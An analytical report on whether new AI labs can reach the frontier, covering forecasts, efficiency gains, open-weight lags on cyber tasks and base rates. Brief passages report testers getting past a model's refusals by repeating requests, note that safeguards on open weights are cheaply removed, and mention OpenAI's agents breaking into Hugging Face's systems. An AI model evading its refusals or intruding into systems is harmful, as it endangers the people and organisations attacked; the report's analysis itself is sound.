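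A leader could still pull away without self-sustaining acceleration if its researchers have better tools than everyone else. Suppose the 9% figure holds, and a leader's AI is eight ECI points better than a newcomer's. If each lab could use only its own AI, the leader's researchers would be twice as productive. If the newcomer could buy the leader's latest product, and that product was three points behind the leader's internal model, the leader's researchers would be only about 30% more productive.

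Newcomers can now buy these tools. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and coding agents have become model developers' biggest source of business. The leaders therefore earn much of the money they reinvest by selling products that make their competitors' researchers more productive.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows mathematically why such sharing matters. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use, as the amount of further improvement each improvement leads to, after accounting for research getting harder. Gains amplify from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If each gain at either of two labs leads to 0.7 of a further gain in the same lab and 0.4 in the other, neither lab could sustain the process alone, but the two together can because the total is 1.1.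 In this example both labs speed up, and neither necessarily pulls ahead.

Burtsev's paper demonstrates a mechanism but does not measure how much labs gain from one another. The channels he describes exist, since labs hire each other's staff, reuse the same software and sometimes use the same models. He also shows that amplification can stop when a line of research becomes too hard to improve, which would give followers time to catch up.

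However, the leaders may share their tools less freely in future. Cost is one obstacle. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A neolab that wanted to use agents as heavily would have to buy that computing from a competitor or run weaker models itself.

The leaders could also stop selling their best models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so for long, even for safety reasons, newcomers would have to do their research with much weaker tools, and the case for a lasting lead would be far stronger.

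FutureSearch's claim about neolab investors is too strong. Discovery Loop was set up to automate machine-learning research, so its backers are betting on recursive self-improvement. An investor could also expect rapid progress and think newcomers will share in it, or hope that an established company buys the lab first.

### Forecasts for six neolabs

FutureSearch asked how much computing power each of six neolabs will have at the end of 2028, how much money it will have raised by then, how many senior people it will have hired from the three biggest labs by August 2027, and when it will first have a frontier model. The test for a frontier model is again a top-five place on a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, credible reporting and expert judgement.

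The table gives the median forecasts, with the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Computing power is in gigawatts (GW) of electricity.

| Lab | Median date of first frontier model | 10th to 90th percentile | Median compute, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW |
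| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 GW |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 GW |

These are judgements based on public evidence. For SSI, FutureSearch considered the lab's funding, its deal with Nvidia and a rumour that it would release a model in August. It also looked at the closest precedent, Thinking Machines' Inkling, which was far behind the leading models when it was released. FutureSearch expected SSI to need at least one very large training run on its new chips, and then time for leaks or outside experts to establish how good the result was.

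The ranges are wide. SSI's covers almost 12 years, and FutureSearch gives four of the six labs at least a 10% chance of never reaching the frontier. The medians are also unstable. FutureSearch's August rationale for SSI gave early 2029, about two years earlier than the date in the table. The rumoured August release never came, and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lowered its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%.

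Computing power explains only part of the ranking. Thinking Machines has by far the highest compute forecast, though it is only about a tenth of the ten gigawatts that OpenAI's Stargate programme is heading towards. Its median date is later than SSI's because Inkling was so far from the top five. Reflection has much less computing power than Thinking Machines but a slightly earlier date. This is partly because it is hiring quickly and publishes its models, so outsiders would soon notice a strong one. Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, when fifth place required 54.

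The test's definition also makes the dates later. FutureSearch's August rationale treats the top five as the five best models, all of which came from Anthropic or OpenAI at the time. Under that reading, a neolab could become the world's third-best developer and still fail the test.

Even so, FutureSearch's forecasts are less discouraging for neolabs than its conclusion. It gives three labs each at least an even chance of reaching the frontier by January 2032. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be about 88%. Their chances are surely linked, but even if they were perfectly linked, the probability would be slightly above a half. FutureSearch thinks this will be too late because it expects superhuman AI around 2031. Someone who accepts its forecasts for the labs but expects slower progress towards superintelligence could reasonably conclude that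 a new lab will reach the frontier within about five years.

### Three reasons for doubt

A forecaster could have made much of the same case against Anthropic in 2021. Training costs were already growing at the rate Cottier and colleagues found. Anthropic's founders had quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), but that money would probably not have bought the hardware behind GPT-4. FutureSearch itself notes that a shortage of computing power never stopped Anthropic.

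But a few hundred million dollars bought much more then. It was several times the cost of GPT-4's final training run, whereas $2 billion now pays for about two months of Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use. Anthropic also started before ChatGPT, when no competitor could fund its research from chatbot or coding-agent sales on today's scale. Its success is therefore good evidence that rising costs alone do not keep newcomers out, but weaker evidence that a newcomer can catch up with companies that earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

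A new method could make much of that spending less relevant, and Ineffable, AMI and probably SSI are hoping to find one. But Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on increasing amounts of computing, so a small lab may struggle to find or prove such a method. The lab would also have to stop the leaders from copying the method and running it on far more chips. SSI's secrecy could help, although a single departing researcher might give the idea away. FutureSearch's late dates for AMI and Ineffable are weak evidence about whether their methods will work, because text-based indices may not capture progress in world models or in learning from experience.

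The leaders' advantage has also proved less durable than it looked last summer. In August, FutureSearch asked how neolabs could compete when even Google, Meta and xAI could not keep up. Later that month, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported that Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, had scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and just below Anthropic's Fable 5. Meta competed mainly on price, and its models included one small enough to run on a laptop.

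Neither company had clearly caught up. OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models they had not released, and a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind. But the recovery is evidence that a lab can still close the gap after falling behind. If AI-assisted research had already given the leaders a compounding advantage, Grok should have fallen further behind.

The recovery was expensive, though. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and brought in Scale's chief executive to lead the work. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for the coding company Cursor. Meta's investment in Scale alone was more than half of what The Economist's 29 neolabs had raised in total. A neolab could get that much money by selling itself to a company such as Meta or SpaceX, but that would strengthen an existing competitor instead of adding a new one.

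## The view that late arrivals matter even if they never lead

A lab can matter for safety without reaching the frontier. A model that can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack is dangerous whether or not a better model exists, and labs a year or two behind the leaders may eventually build such models too. On this view, the number of developers that matter could keep growing even if newcomers can no longer reach the frontier.

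### How falling costs spread capabilities

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Money buys computing operations, and those operations produce performance:

performance = A(H(money))

H is the number of operations that a given sum of money buys, which depends on hardware. A is the performance that those operations yield, which depends on algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year, which helps the leaders as well (the performance effect).

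Suppose a new capability would cost $3 billion to train today, and the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year. A company that can spend $1 billion gets the capability after one year. A company with $100 million gets it after about three years, and a group with $1 million after a little over seven. Large investors therefore find new capabilities first, and the others follow after a delay:

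delay in years = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

Given a threefold yearly gain, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is always 2.1 years behind. It can close the gap only if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that task has almost no room to improve.

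In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax each assumption.

The leaders' budgets have grown quickly, which widens their lead but does not delay anyone else. The date at which $100 million becomes enough to reach a given capability depends on efficiency, not on what the leaders spend. The number of developers at any fixed level below the frontier can therefore grow even as costs at the frontier rise.

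Unequal access to new methods delays followers. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. When methods are secret, followers have to wait for leaks, rediscover the methods themselves or, as neolabs do, hire people who know them. Some large companies also design their own chips, which they can probably use for less than outsiders pay.

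The third assumption matters most, because people can use a capability without training a model. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run and modify the model, and the developer can never withdraw it. Theft could have the same result. The capability can then spread in a day, when it would otherwise have taken years to spread through falling costs.

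### How quickly training gets cheaper

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency differ widely. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. One Epoch AI estimate is about sixfold a year. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, puts the gain at 16-fold to 60-fold.

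| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after two years | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| 6 times | $2.8 million | $77,000 |
| 16 times | $390,000 | $1,500 |
| 60 times | $28,000 | $8 |

At the highest rate, the cost of training a $100 million model would fall to $8 in four years. That is implausible, so either the rate cannot last that long or it includes something besides better training methods.

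The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Those near threefold are based on how well models predict text for a given amount of compute. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be higher because those scores also reflect improvements in post-training and data, as well as tuning for the tests. The highest estimates come from finding the model that matches an earlier score with the least training compute. Such a model may have gained much of its ability through distillation from a stronger model, whose training compute is not counted.

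The estimate also depends on which models are compared. In data that Epoch AI published with a comparison of US and Chinese models, Google's Gemma 3 27B scores about five points higher than the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Gemma came out two years later and used about a ninth of the training compute, which implies a gain of at least threefold a year. But Gemma also roughly matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out nine months before it and used about twelve times as much compute, and this implies a gain of about 30-fold a year. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Claude speculative, and much of the difference between those two models may come from their developers' choices rather than nine months of progress.

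Older cases that Pilz and colleagues collected support the lower end of the range. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. These declines partly reflect cheaper hardware, whose performance per dollar doubled about every two years. If algorithms alone improved threefold a year, that hardware trend and the better algorithms would together cut the $100 million cost to about $5.6 million after two years.

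### How far behind the followers are

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 ECI points. The four-month figure uses a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. That is close to the 6.4 months it would take to gain 8 points at the usual rate of 15 points a year.

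The lag looks similar in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate cyber index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that this index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A study by Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

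Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). AISI also asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so these results do not show how either model would do against a well-protected company. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

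The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) obtained similar results. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and comparable overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind US ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap was longest early on, as no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. This evidence partly overlaps with the evidence on open-weight models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

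These lags are shorter than differences in computing power alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi came within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer with an eleventh of the compute should need about 2.2 years to catch up. Faster efficiency gains, distillation and tuning for benchmarks could each explain part of the difference.

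### Why the true gap is probably larger

The ECI generally leaves out models that labs keep in-house. Suppose an open model is four months behind the best public model, and a leader's internal model is another three months ahead. The true lag is then seven months. If leaders withhold more of their models while followers keep publishing theirs, the measured gap could shrink even as the true gap grows.

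Tuning for public benchmarks also makes open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and poor hosting may lower those models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

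A measured lag also describes a catch-up that has already happened. DeepSeek's R1 crossed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview did, but *How far behind are open models?* points out that it is unclear whether this was the gap when o1-preview came out or when R1 did. AISI warns that GLM-5.2's results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

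The public gap still matters for misuse, because a criminal can download an open model but normally cannot use one that OpenAI keeps in-house. The hidden part of the lead matters more for preparation, since a lab that tests its internal models well may learn of a danger months before the public does.

### Why the number of developers keeps rising

If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the number of developers that matter for safety can rise even if the same three companies always lead. A single company built GPT-3 in 2020. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, according to an estimate cited in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). This count probably understates the spread of GPT-3-level capability, because matching GPT-3 took less compute by 2024. The number of developers at GPT-5's level likewise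 grew from one to at least ten within a year.

But the number of developers that could train a model at a given level will probably rise faster than the number that do. Once a good open model is available, few people have reason to spend even $1 million reproducing it, because they can adapt the existing one. Small teams with access to a model's parameters can also cheaply remove its safeguards, though sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Counting labs therefore leaves out many of the people whose choices affect how a capability is used, while the developer that first publishes a dangerous model matters a great deal.

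The capability level at which models become dangerous can also change. If everyone fixes the common software flaws that a model can find, that model goes from a serious threat to a minor one. How much danger the growing number of capable developers adds therefore depends partly on what society does before they arrive.

### Using the lead to prepare

Bernardi and colleagues conclude that governments cannot rely only on controlling which models companies build and release. Rules that apply above a fixed level of capability would cover smaller and smaller developers, and someday perhaps individual citizens, which the researchers consider impractical and undesirable. They also want society to adapt, by reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread.

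Adaptation can reduce harm at several points. To protect power grids and hospitals from AI-assisted attacks, governments could agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders, which would deter some attempts. Companies could use AI to find and fix security flaws so that fewer attacks succeed. Hospitals could install backup power so that a successful attack does less damage.

The leaders' head start gives time for this work. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release new systems in stages and that governments encourage them to offer their best models for defence. Defenders could then use a leading model to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with widely available models. AISI also describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders to prepare.

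A few months is very little time, though. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Replacing old hospital software or adding spare capacity to a power grid can easily take longer than the measured lag, so preparations have to begin before any model has the capability. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, set some precedent by investing in stronger infrastructure security in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws.

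### Can stronger models contain weaker ones?

One objection is that followers add little danger if the leaders always have better models to defend with. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in some fields. Large companies also have more chips, so they could run more copies of a defensive model even if an attacker's model were equally good. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks it could handle from about 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5 hours, which illustrates how much computing at the time of use can matter. However, a well-funded attacker can buy more computing too.

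Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital takes longer to adapt.

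An experiment with the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's point about speed. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the code can reveal the flaw to an attacker. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A stronger defensive model might find more flaws, but that alone would not solve the problem, because each published fix would give attackers another clue until users had updated.

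In biology, defence may be much harder than attack. A very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. The leading developers may not be the first to reach a dangerous capability in this field, because specialised models can need little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, used about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3. Controls on physical materials, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, may then protect people better than a more capable model would.

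Defence also becomes harder when the attacker is a state that can train models close to the frontier, or when followers' models can already do a task almost as well as any model could. Some defences may be unacceptable. Protecting people from AI-generated manipulation, for instance, might require a company or government to monitor private messages.

Stronger models would help least if the danger came from AI that its own developers could not control. A leading developer could hardly rely on such a model for defence. The developer could recognise the problem and decide not to deploy the model, but as training became cheaper, more developers could build a similar one, and any of them might decide to deploy it.

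## How long new labs have taken to reach the top tier

Six labs founded since 2015 have built a model within six months of the frontier. The five founded after OpenAI each took about three years or less to do so. Of the six, only OpenAI and Anthropic have held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Mistral has since fallen more than a year behind the frontier.

The table below covers twelve labs, using scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. A model counts as within six months of the frontier if, on its release date, it was no more than 7.5 points below the best released model and the frontier had first reached its score no more than six months earlier. The second condition matters most in early 2024, when GPT-4 had led for a year, because a model slightly worse than GPT-4 was then close in points but about a year behind.

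| Lab | Founded | Within six months of the frontier | Among the five best developers | Top-five model | First place | Developer rank, mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | By March 2023 | By March 2023 | By March 2023 | By March 2023 | 2nd |
| Cohere | 2019 | No score | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| Anthropic | 2021 | July 2023 | July 2023 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 1st |
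| Inflection | 2022 | No score | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| Adept | 2022 | No score | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| Mistral | 2023 | July 2024 | December 2023 | February 2024 | Never | 13th |
| Moonshot | 2023 | January 2026 | November 2025 | Never | Never | 3rd |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | January 2025 | May 2024 | May 2024 | Never | 7th |
| xAI | July 2023 | December 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 | Never | 6th |
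| Reflection AI | March 2024 | No score | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | No score | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | 10th |

The scores start in 2023, so OpenAI may have reached the top tier earlier than its dates suggest. It built GPT-3 in 2020, within five years of its founding. The founding dates are also approximate because a company's incorporation, public launch and first funding can be months apart, so the table gives only the year for most labs. xAI's date comes from Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, which puts the company's incorporation about 19 months before February 2025.

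Based on these dates, xAI took about 17 months to come within six months of the frontier. Mistral took at most 19 months, and DeepSeek at most about two years. Anthropic and Moonshot took between one and a half and three years. Using only the points check would make the dates for Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot five to eight months earlier.

Developers used to reach the top five more easily. In December 2023, Mistral became the third-best developer with Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 8 points below GPT-4. A month earlier, the Chinese company 01.AI had briefly held third place with a weaker model. By mid-August 2026, eight developers were within six months of the frontier, so three of them (xAI, DeepSeek and Meta) were outside the top five.

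A lab can lose fifth place within a day. Z.ai became the fifth-best developer on 7 April 2026 with GLM-5.1, and Meta pushed it to sixth on 8 April with Muse Spark.

Moonshot has ranked among the top five developers, but none of its models has ranked among the top five models. When Kimi K3 made Moonshot the third-best developer in July 2026, the model ranked eighth, behind seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

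### How close new labs came, and how far they fell back

A lab's lag grows until it releases a better model, so the lag is usually smallest on a release date and largest just before one. The figures below use ECI scores as of February 2026 and compare each lab's best model with a trend line through the record-holding models.

| Lab | Closest to the frontier | Furthest behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead, December 2024 | 5.7 months, September 2024 |
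| xAI | 1.0 month behind, July 2025 | 11.5 months, April 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months behind, February 2025 | 7.1 months, February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months behind, January 2025 | 11.9 months, December 2024 |
| Mistral | 4.6 months behind, July 2024 | 17.8 months, February 2026 |

xAI made its closest approach about two years after its founding, and DeepSeek and Mistral made theirs in their first two years. Single releases account for much of the movement. Anthropic was at its furthest and its closest in the same month, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut its lag from 7.1 months to 1.2. DeepSeek went from almost a year behind to less than two months behind within weeks, after releasing V3 in late December 2024 and R1 in January.

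The lags are different when measured against the best released model instead of the trend line. On the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek's R1 was 2.4 months behind OpenAI's o1, xAI's Grok 4 was half a month behind o3-pro, and Mistral Large 2 was two months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral's figure changes most because the best model of July 2024 was itself below the trend line.

Both methods ignore models that the leaders had built but not released. Interconnects argues that DeepSeek and xAI could outshine OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025 partly because the latter two were holding back stronger models. OpenAI's o3 allows a rough check. Epoch AI dates o3's announcement to 20 December 2024, four months before customers could use it. If the announced model was as good as the one released in April, R1 was almost six months behind the frontier in January and only narrowly passes the six-month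 test.

Mistral's later record shows how much harder it is to stay close to the frontier than to get close. Between July 2024 and February 2026, the best ECI score from any lab rose by 26 points, from 130 to 156, while Mistral's best rose by 8, from 127.5 to 135.3. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, added another 7 points, but the best score was then 161.7 and Mistral was still 15 months behind. By mid-August, with no better model from Mistral in the table, the gap was back to 16 months.

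DeepSeek and xAI also fell back but recovered. DeepSeek was ten months behind when it released V4 Pro in April 2026, and an August update cut the gap to just under six months. xAI was nearly eight months behind in late April and about five months behind after it released Grok 4.6 in August.

New model releases can quickly change the number of developers near the frontier. On 2 August 2026, four developers were within six months of the best score. By 13 August there were eight, because Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek had released better models. Meta and DeepSeek made the six-month cutoff by about 0.2 points, or less than a week of progress at the frontier. A count made this way therefore needs an exact date.

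### Grok 3 and the choice of test

When xAI announced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, many people thought the company had reached the frontier. Interconnects judged Grok 3 state of the art on some important benchmarks, at least among publicly available models. After trying it for about two hours with its reasoning mode on, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy placed it near OpenAI's strongest models and called the speed of xAI's rise "unprecedented".

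Interconnects was more cautious about the published results. xAI reported results from four language-model evaluations, while DeepSeek and Google had recently reported 10 to 20 when launching models. Developers tend to choose tests on which their models do well, and OpenAI's announced scores for o3 were clearly higher than Grok's. Interconnects concluded that xAI was catching up with the leaders but still trained models less efficiently.

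Grok 3 also came first in every category on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. It led by about 20 rating points, so it would win only slightly more than half of its comparisons with the runner-up. Models that rarely refuse requests are also known to rank higher on the site. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had topped every category a few weeks earlier.

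Outside developers could not use Grok 3 through xAI's programming interface until 9 April, which Epoch AI treats as its release date. On that date it ranked sixth of 102 models. Based on the September 2026 scores, it would have ranked fourth on the day it was announced, behind o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. Between the announcement and 9 April, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both scored higher than Grok 3.

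| Test | At the announcement, February 2025 | At the April release |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on Chatbot Arena | 1st | Not compared |
| ECI, counting models | 4th | 6th |
| ECI, counting developers | 3rd | 5th |
| Gap to the best ECI score | 2.9 months | 4.4 months |

The February column assumes that the version xAI announced was as capable as the version it released in April. Even under that assumption, xAI either led the field 19 months after incorporation or took two years to produce a top-five model, depending on the test.

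Other dates for xAI are just as fragile. The December 2024 date in the first table rests on an updated version of Grok-2, which was within 7.5 points of the frontier for only five days before OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI also gives two release dates for a smaller reasoning model, Grok-3 mini. An older list gives 9 April 2025, when the model's score would have ranked fifth. The September 2026 list gives 24 June, by which time several better models were available. With the earlier date, xAI's first top-five model would come three months sooner.

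### Who has held first place

As of August 2026, Anthropic is the only lab founded since 2021 to have set an ECI record. Its Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, about three years after the company was founded. But the difference was only 0.3 points, and both scores have margins of error of several points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead by 1.2 points in June 2024.

Since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in first place, the lead has passed from one model to another 17 times, and the median stay has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These changes overstate how open first place has been, because several were one OpenAI model replacing another. Of the 18 models that have held the record since March 2023 in Epoch AI's September list, OpenAI made 13, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two.

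The list of record-holders also depends on the edition of the index. The September 2026 scores put Claude Fable 5 in first place from June, 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic had not held the record since 2024. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

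The leader on the Artificial Analysis index can change without any new model. In September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by five points on version 4.1.1, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. The lead fell to two points on version 4.2 four days later, and the two models tied on version 4.3 three days after that. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests and raised the share of questions that developers cannot see in advance from 20% to 45%.

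First place can even depend on how long a model is allowed to work. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for the lead on that index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi notes that Fable leads only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the leading models tie at 62.

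A new lab could therefore rank first on one index for a few weeks without having a lasting lead. Grok 3's time at the top of Chatbot Arena was arguably an example. Anthropic's position is stronger because it has set records more than two years apart.

### First models from the recent wave

The neolabs have started to release models, but none has come close to the top tier. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, 17 months after the lab was founded. According to Artificial Analysis, Inkling was the company's first production language model, although the company had shown research previews before. FutureSearch reports that Inkling ranked thirteenth of roughly a hundred models at launch.

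At about the same age, xAI was less than five months behind the frontier with its updated Grok-2. Inkling Small, which scored higher on the ECI than Thinking Machines' other model, Inkling, was almost ten months behind. But Inkling Small uses only 12 billion parameters for each token, less than a third as many as Inkling, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that no open-weight model of its size or smaller scored higher. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered 31% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for Inkling.

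PYMNTS reports that Thinking Machines followed these with another lower-cost model in November. A company can build a good business on small, cheap models without getting closer to first place, so the lab's position on a capability index may partly reflect what it has chosen to build.

Reflection AI took longer to make its first release, Beam 1.0, which came out on 16 October 2026, 31 months after the company's founding. It scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, where fifth place required 54. In early September, fifth place had required 48, according to TRT Haber. If both figures come from the same version of the index, the threshold rose by six points in about six weeks. Reflection was older at its first release than xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral had been when they came within six months of the frontier.

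A lab with a weak first model can still build a strong one later, though. Mistral's first scored model, Mistral 7B, was 14 points below GPT-4 in September 2023. Ten months later, Mistral Large 2 was only 2.5 points below the leader. DeepSeek's earliest scored models, from November 2023, were at least 30 points below GPT-4. Just over 14 months later, R1 was 3 points below o1. Those early DeepSeek models specialized in coding, and the index can underrate such models, so DeepSeek's general ability probably improved less than its scores did.

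SSI has not released anything that outsiders can benchmark in the two and a half years since its founding. If it reaches the top tier, outsiders may not find out until months later, and the recorded time from founding would then overstate how long it took.

### New teams inside established companies

Some companies have rebuilt their AI research around a new team. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked second among scored models when it came out in July 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, and by February 2026 Meta was 19.5 months behind the trend. By then it had set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose staff started working together in the summer of 2025.

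That team's Muse Spark came out in April 2026, less than five months behind the best model. The team took less than a year to reach that point, compared with about 17 months for the fastest new lab in the first table. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among all labs.

This recovery is poor evidence of how quickly a new company can catch up, because the team had Meta's money and computing power from the start. The phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo team also has a large company behind it, although the September ECI list has no score for its models.

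The boundary between the two classes is blurry. The world's richest man backed xAI, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Both count as new labs here because they were new companies set up to develop AI. If they were excluded, four of ten labs would have come within six months of the frontier, instead of six of twelve.

### Base rates and their uncertainty

The share of new labs that succeed depends mostly on which labs one counts. Each 95% interval in the table below shows the underlying success rates reasonably consistent with the result, if the labs were independent draws from one population.

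| Labs counted | Result | Number | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve labs in the first table | Came within six months of the frontier | 6 of 12 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| The nine of them founded by 2023 | Came within six months of the frontier | 6 of 9 | 67% | 30% to 93% |
| The twelve plus seven less successful labs | Came within six months of the frontier | 6 of 19 | 32% | 13% to 57% |
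| The nine plus The Economist's 29 neolabs | Came within six months of the frontier | 6 of 38 | 16% | 6% to 31% |
| The twelve labs in the first table | Within six months in mid-August 2026 | 5 of 12 | 42% | 15% to 72% |
| The ten founded since 2021 | Held first place on the ECI | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |

Counting only the nine older labs gives the most encouraging result, but it introduces survivorship bias. People remember DeepSeek and Mistral because they did well. Epoch AI's September list also includes models from seven young companies that didn't pass both checks (01.AI, Baichuan, MiniMax, MosaicML, Prime Intellect, Stability AI and Z.ai). Adding them cuts the rate from 50% to 32%. The lower rate still leaves out any lab that closed before it released a model worth testing.

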